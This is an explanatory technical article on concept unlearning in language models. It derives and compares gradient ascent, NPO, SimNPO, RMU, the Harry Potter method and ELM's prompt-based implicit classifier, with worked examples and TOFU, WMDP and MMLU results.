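# Training language models to unlearn a concept by reweighting what they generate

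## What it means to make a concept less likely

Concept unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer produces text about, or shows knowledge of, a broad subject such as biological weapons or the world of Harry Potter. It belongs to machine unlearning, which began with the narrower problem of removing one person's data from a trained model. Developers want it because models trained on web text learn material that nobody chose for them, and retraining without that material is expensive. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and many unlearning methods lower those probabilities where the concept comes up. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model's own probabilities to judge which text belongs to the concept.

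### From logits to the probability of a text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a number, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Harry went back to" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Hogwarts" with a logit of 2, "London" with 1 and "bed" with 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the logit of "Hogwarts" from 2 to 0 reduces its probability to 0.21 and raises "London" to 0.58 and "bed" to 0.21. Subtracting 2 from the logit has the same effect as multiplying the token's old probability by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, and then rescaling all three probabilities to sum to one. This is called tilting.

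The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(x)=\prod_t P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Token probabilities multiply, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.01. Small changes to each token therefore compound. If a method cuts the probability of each token in a twenty-token sentence by a fifth, the whole sentence becomes almost ninety times less likely.

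A concept is more than a list of tokens. If a developer banned the word "Hogwarts", the model could still describe a castle where children learn magic. To make the concept less likely, a method has to lower the combined probability of all the texts that belong to it, so it needs a way to identify them.

### Measuring and training a change

Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities $q$ predict outcomes that follow the probabilities $p$: $H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$. When a training text supplies the one correct next token, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that token's probability. For "Hogwarts", the value is 0.41 before the change above and 1.55 after.

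Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of $p$, so it is zero when the two distributions agree. While $p$ stays fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence, and vice versa. The order of the distributions matters: the divergence from the original three probabilities to the altered ones is 0.47, and in the opposite direction it is 0.43.

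Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of texts, adjusting its weights step by step to lower a chosen loss, often the cross-entropy. Fine-tuning on "Harry went back to bed" raises the probability of "bed" after "Harry went back to" and lowers the combined probability of the alternatives.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers have to be trained. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ that it adapts and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0+BA$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 4, that leaves 32,768 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, so anyone who receives an unlearning adapter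 as a separate file can undo the unlearning.

### Three aims under one name

The oldest aim is to remove the influence of particular training examples. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data as well, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. The reference for success is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining does, so agreement on a finite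 list of prompts is not enough. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, uses $p_0$, $p^*$ and $p_u$ for the output distributions of the original, retrained and unlearned models, respectively. Unlearning is more successful the closer $p_u$ is to $p^*$.

Removing knowledge of a broad concept is a different request from removing individual training data points, and *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) treats it as a separate requirement. A concept has no single reference model $p^*$, because someone has to decide which data to delete before retraining, and each choice gives a different model. If a developer deletes only the Harry Potter novels, the reviews, encyclopaedia entries, fan fiction and travel pages about King's Cross station remain. Deleting every text about wizards, owls or boarding schools would remove far more than anyone asked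 for. Bogen and colleagues make the argument with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything about comic books, spiders, humanoid figures and the colours red and blue also removes much that nobody objected to.

Even if the concept is clearly defined, removing it from the training data may not stop a model from generating it, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any record of a certain phone number may still generate it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. A model might also use ordinary chemistry to work out how to make a toxic molecule, which would be more dangerous.

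The third aim is to teach a model to refuse. A developer fine-tunes it to answer questions about the subject with "I do not know" or a polite no. This training can leave the underlying knowledge in place, so Xu and colleagues hold that refusal alone does not establish removal. Adversarial prompts can also bypass refusal training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, cite this as a main reason for trying unlearning instead, since a model without the knowledge could not reveal it.

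Despite its name, concept unlearning may not deliver that advantage. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, call it a candidate solution rather than a settled one, because current methods may only obscure what a model has learned. Bogen and colleagues go further and classify methods that make certain outputs less likely as output suppression. They consider these methods closer to alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, than to unlearning in the original sense. Under their classification, a method that lowers the probability of a concept is suppression, and claiming that the model has lost the knowledge requires separate evidence.

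### What should take the concept's place

Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of "Hogwarts" raises the total probability of the other possible next tokens. If there is a retrained reference model, its probabilities show how to divide the increase among them. Otherwise, the method's designer has to choose the next-token probabilities, which are called the target distribution.

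Some definitions don't specify what the model should output instead. *LACUNA* (2026), following earlier work, requires only that the output on a forget-set prompt deviate substantially from the undesired response. Without a specified replacement, the output can become incoherent. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do worse on the forget set while holding its predictions steady elsewhere. After two passes through the forget set, the model answered a question about a writer's future career with half a sensible sentence and then the word "running", over and over. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) attributes such failures to a missing specification and proposes that a target should state both the scope of the unlearning and the response to give within it. It uses a refusal with reasons as that response, while ELM aims for text that a person without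 expertise might write. Both choices have drawbacks. A refusal reveals that the subject is off limits, and a fluent novice's answer may be wrong without giving the reader any sign of it.

When the target is a concept, the forget set is only a sample of texts about it, and the retain set is a sample of texts on which the model should behave as before. The choice of retain set matters. In one run by Maini and colleagues, as a model lost facts about some invented authors, it also got much worse at answering questions about other invented authors, less so about real authors, and hardly at all about the world in general. Damage spreads to neighbouring subjects first, which is a reason to include texts about them in the retain set.

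Dual-use subjects make this harder because the same knowledge can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Kale and Harris built 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, each pairing a harmful use of a concept with a benign one. They scored models by subtracting their harmfulness in the harmful cases from their helpfulness in the benign ones. They tested four unlearning methods on four models. The methods reduced the memorised harmful text, but all fell well short of a reference model that had never been trained on it.

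### What people want it for

Concept unlearning is best suited to removing hazardous knowledge, because the concern is a capability that doesn't come from any single document. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

Copyright fits concept unlearning less well. Newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles, but US copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas or facts. Erasing all knowledge of Harry Potter therefore removes more than the law protects. Bogen and colleagues also note that no formula can determine in advance which outputs a court would find substantially similar to the original.

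Privacy requests usually concern one person and a limited set of records, so they are closer to the first aim. Developers face pressure to honor these requests, but the law is unsettled. Xu and colleagues cite the 15 million euro fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which OpenAI later overturned in court.

### Three tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (another version of the paper gives 4,157). Because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, Li and colleagues collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and had at least two experts check each one. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25 percent, and on the full set it would land within about 1.4 points of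 that figure 19 times out of 20. A score far below 25 percent would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A low score can also be misleading if the model retains the knowledge in a form that four-option questions do not bring out.

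Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) has the same format but the opposite role in unlearning research, where a fall in the MMLU score is a sign of collateral damage. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented the benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathering 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model's choice is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest next-token probability, so a model fine-tuned to refuse in conversation can still rank the right letter first.

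TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gets around the missing reference model by inventing its subject matter. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors who do not exist, then fine-tuned a model on all of them and tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since no real text mentions these people, a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors shows what ignorance of the others looks like. For each forget-set question the test computes a truth ratio:

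$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, a sign that the model still prefers the truth. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference. Its p-value is the "forget quality": a low one means that the test can tell the two models apart, a high one that it cannot, which is weaker than proof that they are the same. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when removing just two authors.

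*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this measure. It applies the measure after a series of removals, to all the removed authors together, so the score drops if the model's knowledge of any of them returns. But a good result on TOFU is limited evidence about unlearning concepts, because the model learned TOFU's facts from one small, known set of texts, while its knowledge of virology came from many documents that nobody has listed.

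### Four criteria

Gandikota and colleagues judge a method by four criteria, and they serve well for comparing methods of every kind.

The model should show little knowledge of the concept, a property called innocence. Scoring near 25 percent on WMDP, which is chance level on its four-choice questions, counts towards innocence, as does still failing when the questions are reworded. *LACUNA* lists generalisation to paraphrases as a separate requirement.

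After unlearning, the model should keep its other abilities (specificity). MMLU is the usual test of this, though an average over its 57 subjects can hide damage in the few that are closely related to the concept.

After unlearning, the model should write fluent text when the concept comes up (seamlessness). Gandikota and colleagues measure this by computing the text's perplexity under a second language model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy per token, and lower values mean more predictable text. Endless repetition is also predictable, so someone still has to read the samples.

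Finally, the knowledge should not come back (robustness). Gandikota and colleagues test this with GCG, an automated search for token strings that make a model produce what its developers tried to prevent. Users who can fine-tune a model have a stronger tool, because they can also reteach it the subject. So recovery after extensive fine-tuning on virology would be weak evidence that the unlearning had failed, but recovery after a little fine-tuning on unrelated text would suggest that the knowledge was never removed.

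## Pushing probability down without a classifier

The simplest unlearning methods train the model to assign lower probability to the texts in a forget set, without checking whether any other text belongs to the concept. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and newer papers still use them as baselines. Their losses differ mainly in how strongly they keep lowering a text's probability once it is already low, and in whether they specify what the model should generate instead.

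### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy on a text, and gradient ascent raises it instead. That amounts to minimising the average log-probability of the forget set, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the response that the model should unlearn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

The loss here is the log probability of a response, which has no lower limit even though the probability itself cannot fall below zero. Cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.000001 lowers the loss by another 4.6. Training can always reduce the loss further, and no loss value indicates that the model has forgotten the response.

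The gradient has a matching defect, because it is weakest when the model has the most to unlearn. If $p$ is the probability of the forget-set token, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that token's logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. Each training step therefore lowers the forget-set token's logit in proportion to $1-p$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. When the model is almost certain of the forget-set token, $1-p$ is close to zero and training hardly changes the model, a weakness that Eldan and Russinovich noted in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). As $p$ approaches zero, the gradient on the forget-set token's logit approaches its maximum size, even though there is nothing left to unlearn.

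Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When they trained it to forget two of the 200 invented authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. The model's other abilities also collapsed, and it began to write gibberish. Stopping early avoids the worst of this, but they found no pattern in when to stop. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of its panel of 14 methods because the loss on retain-set text exploded within tens of steps and TOFU's combined score for remaining abilities dropped to 0.000.

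A common repair, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{GA}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

The second term grows when retain-set text becomes less likely, so it can limit the ascent. But it protects only what the retain set covers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier findings that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates despite the second term.

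### Where the freed probability goes

The gradient ascent loss depends only on the probability of the forget-set text. It is the same whatever replaces the forget-set text, so what the model generates instead depends on its existing probabilities and on side effects of the updates.

In the earlier example, "Harry went back to" is followed by "Hogwarts" with probability 0.67, "London" with 0.24 and "bed" with 0.09. If training applies five ascent steps of size 1 directly to the logits, "Hogwarts" falls below 0.01, "London" rises to 0.95 and "bed" falls to 0.04. Removing "Hogwarts" and rescaling the rest would instead give "London" 0.73 and "bed" 0.27. The results differ because each ascent step raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative's lead over the others grows with every step.

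*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the squeezing effect, in which gradient ascent moves probability away from unlikely outputs and onto the most likely remaining one. The effect gets stronger as the target text gets less likely, so it worsens if gradient ascent continues after the model has forgotten the text.

When training lowers the probability of one answer, a language model's most likely remaining output is often another way of giving the same answer. Li, Wang and colleagues used negative preference optimisation, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, to remove 10 percent of the invented writers in TOFU from a small Llama 3.2 model. In the example they print, the probability of the original answers fell from 0.98 to 0.06. But when asked what language one of those writers, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in, the model still answered that she mainly writes in English. Eldan and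 Russinovich had described the same problem with Harry Potter's two best friends. The base model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so pushing down "Ron" makes "Hermione" the top choice.

Pushing probability down harder does not lead to a better answer. *ReLearn* (2025) reports that when a model starts with several likely tokens, probability first moves to the other likely tokens, which may be just as sensitive. As training pushes those down too, probability spreads over random tokens. If the model starts with only one likely token, probability goes straight to random ones. This happened to the small Llama model under plain gradient ascent. When asked about the professions of an invented writer's parents, it repeated "always" until the output ended. The automatic scores for that answer were all zero, the best possible result for forgetting.

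Li, Wang and colleagues respond by extending unlearning to the model's own output. One version of their method also lowers the probability of the model's current most likely tokens, and another samples whole responses from the model and adds them to the forget set. This suppresses paraphrases that the original forget set did not include. The method still relies on the assumption that any output to which the model gives high probability after a forget-set prompt should be suppressed.

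### A proof that ascent can fail

Most tokens in a Harry Potter novel have nothing to do with Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of "Hello. My name is" followed by "Harry". Gradient ascent on that text would change what the model predicts after "my name is" more than it would change what the model knows about wizards. A forget set and a retain set in the same language always share material like this.

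*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) proves that such overlap can make gradient ascent fail even when it is combined with training on the retain set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri et al., 2026) cites this proof as a reason to avoid ascent-style losses.

If the forget set is chosen at random, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on new data. With 1,000 random examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4 percent. A method that drives accuracy on such a forget set far below the retrained model's accuracy on new data has therefore moved the model away from the retrained one.

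For forget sets that are not random, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature of its input a weight. In the most extreme case there is one feature, and every example in both sets supports the same weight for it. Retraining without the forget set would therefore change nothing, and leaving the model alone would be perfect unlearning. But the combined loss is the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set, plus a penalty on large weights. The two averages are identical and cancel, leaving only the penalty, which is smallest when the weight is zero, so training erases the feature. With weaker correlations the effect is less extreme, but for a range of forget-set sizes the combined loss still moves the weights away from the retrained solution, starting with the first step, so stopping early does not help.

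Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage either. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues remove two of the 14 data points used to train a toy network with two weights. A network retrained without them classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. Training with the combined loss instead produces a network that classifies 10 correctly, with its weights in a local minimum that ordinary fine-tuning cannot leave.

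The experiments use image classifiers, and most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. In one of the better cases, unlearning 0.2 percent of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining from scratch.

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its proof assumes that the training examples are nearly orthogonal, with almost nothing in common. An ascent step on one example then barely affects the others. In both results, the outcome depends on how much the forget set shares with everything else, and texts about a concept share a great deal with other texts.

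None of these theorems is about language models, and they all measure success by closeness to a retrained model. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of virology may be happy for it to do worse on the forget set than a retrained model would. Damage to shared material is still a problem for that developer, because the retain set has to cover that material.

### Losses whose push fades

If the trouble with gradient ascent is that it never lets up, one solution is a loss that stops pushing once the text is unlikely. Unlikelihood training does this for each token with the loss

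$$\mathcal{L}_{UL}=-\log(1-p)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $p$ is zero. Its derivative with respect to the token's logit is $p$, compared with $1-p$ for gradient ascent, so the push is nearly at full strength when $p$ is 0.99 and almost zero when $p$ is 0.01. This is equivalent to gradient ascent with a weight of $p/(1-p)$ on each token. But the loss still refers only to the token it pushes down, and it raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest alternative gains most here too.

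Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, fades the push for a whole response at once. They derived it from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set response as rejected and dropped the preferred one. The loss compares the response's current probability $p$ with its probability $p_{\text{base}}$ under the base model:

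$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

To find the gradient, write $r=(p/p_{\text{base}})^\beta$. The gradient of $r$ is $\beta r$ times the gradient of $\log p$, because $p_{\text{base}}$ is fixed. Differentiating $\log(1+r)$ divides this by $1+r$, and the $\beta$ cancels against the factor in front:

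$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r}{1+r}\,\nabla\log p\right]$$

This is the gradient from gradient ascent, with each response weighted by $2r/(1+r)$. At the start, $p$ equals $p_{\text{base}}$, so $r$ and the weight are both 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely.

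The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly this happens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r$ approaches 1 for any $p$ above zero, so the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The same limit follows from the loss, which for small $\beta$ is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log p-\log p_{\text{base}}$, where only $\log p$ depends on the model weights being trained.

Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain-set loss was the only method they tested that made the model forget 20 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving its other abilities. Raising the weight of the retain-set loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and those other abilities. Zhang and colleagues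 suggest that the retain-set loss helped the model keep the usual form of an answer while NPO removed the specific facts.

The weights can also fade too soon. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), NPO's average weight dropped close to zero shortly after the first pass through the forget set. Little changed in the remaining training, so NPO had in effect stopped, perhaps before it had finished unlearning.

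The comparison with the base model causes a subtler problem, which *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls reference model bias. NPO measures how far a response's probability has fallen relative to its starting point, so a response the base model had barely learned starts with the same weight as one it had memorized. The weight also depends on the response's length, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the probability of every token has halved, a five-token response still has a weight of 0.83, while a twenty-token response has a weight of 0.40.

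Fan and colleagues' variant, SimNPO, drops the base model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$. In the same notation as above, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\,p^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $p^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long and short responses are on the same scale, and responses that were already unlikely under the model get little push from the start. The margin $\gamma$ is often zero, and raising it strengthens the unlearning but weakens other abilities. With the base model removed, the loss does less to keep the trained model close to it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the base model and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain-set loss.

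### Disrupting the activations instead

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities out of the loss. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, introduced it in the same paper. A language model has many layers, and each one passes a vector of numbers, called activations, to the next for every token. RMU picks a layer and trains the model with two terms:

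$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h-c\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h-h_{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations of the model in training and $h_{\text{base}}$ for those of the base model on the same text. The vector $u$ has a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pulls the activations on forget-set text towards this meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the base model. Training changes the weights of only a few neighbouring layers.

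Neither term in RMU's loss can fall below zero, and the gradient pushing an activation vector toward $cu$ shrinks as the vector gets closer. RMU therefore has a definite end point, which gradient ascent lacks, but that end point is a target for activations in the middle of the network. The later layers turn the disrupted activations into logits, and the loss doesn't specify what those logits should be. If the activations no longer carry information about a question, the model has no basis for choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice test and should score near chance. When it has to write a sentence, the later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training, and the model can produce gibberish.

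The random direction also doesn't depend on what the activations represent. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for this because hazardous and harmless texts share many features, so a disturbance that ignores those features can damage the model's handling of both kinds of text.

Block and colleagues tested these methods on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives averages over five runs for removing 5 and 10 percent of the authors. Answer overlap measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. It was 0.948 before unlearning.

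| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Answer overlap, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Answer overlap, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.950 |
| Gradient difference | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.185 | 0.521 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 |
| RMU | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Gradient ascent seems harmless in the 10 percent test because Block and colleagues' search selected the lowest learning rate it tried, which hardly changed the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues saw the same choice between doing nothing and breaking the model with images. RMU passes the 0.05 threshold for forget quality in the 5 percent test even though none of its answers match the correct ones anymore, so a broken model can score well on forget quality alone.

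These numbers call for some caution because Block and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and chose settings that favoured forget quality over usefulness. Their RMU setting also covered all 32 layers, which may partly explain RMU's collapse. Results also varied between runs, with SimNPO's forget quality at 10 percent ranging from 0.003 to 0.967.

### Choosing a replacement for each token

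Eldan and Russinovich took a different approach in 2023, before most of these losses existed. They trained a model to predict the next token as if it had never read the Harry Potter books.

To estimate the answer, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced copy sees Harry Potter everywhere: it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt refers to the books. A token whose logit rises in the copy is probably specific to them. With $v$ for the logits, the target is

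$$v_{\text{target}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that score higher in the copy. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how strongly it lowers them, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5.

Suppose the base logits for "Hogwarts", "London" and "bed" are 2, 1 and 0, and the reinforced copy's logits are 3, 1 and −0.5. The target logits are then −3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. "Hogwarts" becomes very unlikely, and the other two probabilities keep their original ratio. Without the ReLU, "bed" would have a logit of 2.5 and become the most likely word merely because its logit was slightly lower in the copy.

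This is an early case of tilting, with $\alpha$ as the guidance strength. The difference between the two models scores how closely a token is tied to the books, although Eldan and Russinovich did not describe it as a classifier. They fine-tuned on only the token with the highest target logit, not on the full distribution. Changing $\alpha$ therefore matters only when it changes which token has the highest logit, which in this example happens once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.

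The formula alone was not enough. When a prompt mentions Harry, the base model may already assign "Ron" such a high probability that further training barely raises its logit. The copy may also rank "Hermione" above "Ron" where the base model ranked "Ron" higher, in which case the formula lowers "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely. So Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the base model on the translated text, used its logits in place of $v_{\text{base}}$, and trained the model to make the resulting predictions on the original text.

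Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about one GPU-hour. Within 120 steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A score for familiarity with the books, based on completions of 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. The logit formula alone failed on prompts as basic as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the familiarity score, but it did more damage to other abilities.

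The model still revealed some knowledge of the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but attributed it to an invented series. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted how well the method would work on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace. This matters for hazardous subjects because a step in a laboratory procedure has no obvious generic substitute, and much of the vocabulary also appears in ordinary biology.

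## How a language model acts as its own classifier

Eldan and Russinovich had to train a second copy of their model to identify the tokens that belong to Harry Potter. A prompt can serve much the same purpose without training. If the words "written by an expert in virology" come before a text, a language model gives more probability to the terms a virologist would use. Comparing these probabilities with those it computes without the prompt gives a score for how well the text fits the description. ELM builds its target distribution from such scores. Researchers had already used this idea to reduce toxic text and to steer image generators.

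### A prompt as a class label

Let $c$ be the prompt and $x$ the text that follows it. Running the model on the text with the prompt in front gives $p(x\mid c)$, and running it on the text alone gives $p(x)$. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the label fits the text:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,P(c)}{p(x)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

The prior $P(c)$, which is how common the class is overall, is the same for every text, so it does not affect comparisons between texts. The remaining term is the implicit classifier, which takes only two runs of one model to compute.

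Suppose a paragraph is four times as likely with the expert prompt as without it. If experts write 10 percent of all text, the probability that an expert wrote this paragraph is four times that, or 40 percent. With exact probabilities, the ratio could never exceed 10, because $p(x)$, the paragraph's probability without the prompt, would be an average over expert and non-expert texts. A language model's ratio can exceed that limit, and a ratio of 20 would give a "probability" of 2. It is therefore safer to treat the ratio as a score for ranking texts than as a calibrated probability.

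A language model normally predicts later tokens from earlier ones. The ELM paper, by Gandikota and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule to read this prediction in reverse, treating the earlier tokens as a label for the text that follows. One of its example labels is "You are an expert in bioweapons".

### Two prompts instead of one

ELM uses a pair of prompts. The prompt $c_-$ names the concept to unlearn, and $c_+$ names an alternative, such as a writer with no expertise. The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability of each text by the ratio of the two labels' probabilities, raised to the guidance strength $\eta$:

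$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\left[\frac{P(c_+\mid x)}{P(c_-\mid x)}\right]^{\eta}$$

Applying Bayes' rule to both labels gives

$$\frac{P(c_+\mid x)}{P(c_-\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid c_+)\,P(c_+)/p(x)}{p(x\mid c_-)\,P(c_-)/p(x)}=\frac{p(x\mid c_+)}{p(x\mid c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The two copies of $p(x)$ cancel. The ratio of the priors is the same for every text, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Nobody has to estimate how much of the world's text comes from experts:

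$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c_+)}{p(x\mid c_-)}\right]^{\eta}$$

Rescaling over all possible texts is out of the question, since there are far too many. A model that generates one token at a time can apply the formula to the next token instead. For a candidate token $i$ after the tokens $x_{<t}$, the evidence splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(c_+\mid x_{<t},i)}{P(c_-\mid x_{<t},i)}=\frac{P(c_+\mid x_{<t})}{P(c_-\mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{p(i\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{p(i\mid c_-,x_{<t})}$$

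The factor for the text so far is the same for every candidate, so it cancels too. Only the evidence that the next token adds remains:

$$p^*(i\mid x_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z_t}\,p(i\mid x_{<t})\left[\frac{p(i\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{p(i\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right]^{\eta}$$

Here $Z_t$ is the sum of the unscaled values over the vocabulary, which is easy to compute. In terms of logits, the target is $v+\eta(v_+-v_-)$, where $v$, $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the model's logits with no prompt, with $c_+$ and with $c_-$. This resembles Eldan and Russinovich's formula, but it uses a pair of prompts instead of the copy trained on the books. It also omits the ReLU, so the target can raise a token's logit as well as lower it.

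### An example with three tokens

Suppose the next token can be a technical term, an ordinary word or an expression of doubt. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the expert prompt they are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and with the novice prompt 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At $\eta=1$ the calculation is:

| Next token | Base | Novice ÷ expert | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
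| Technical term | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary word | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Expression of doubt | 0.1 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

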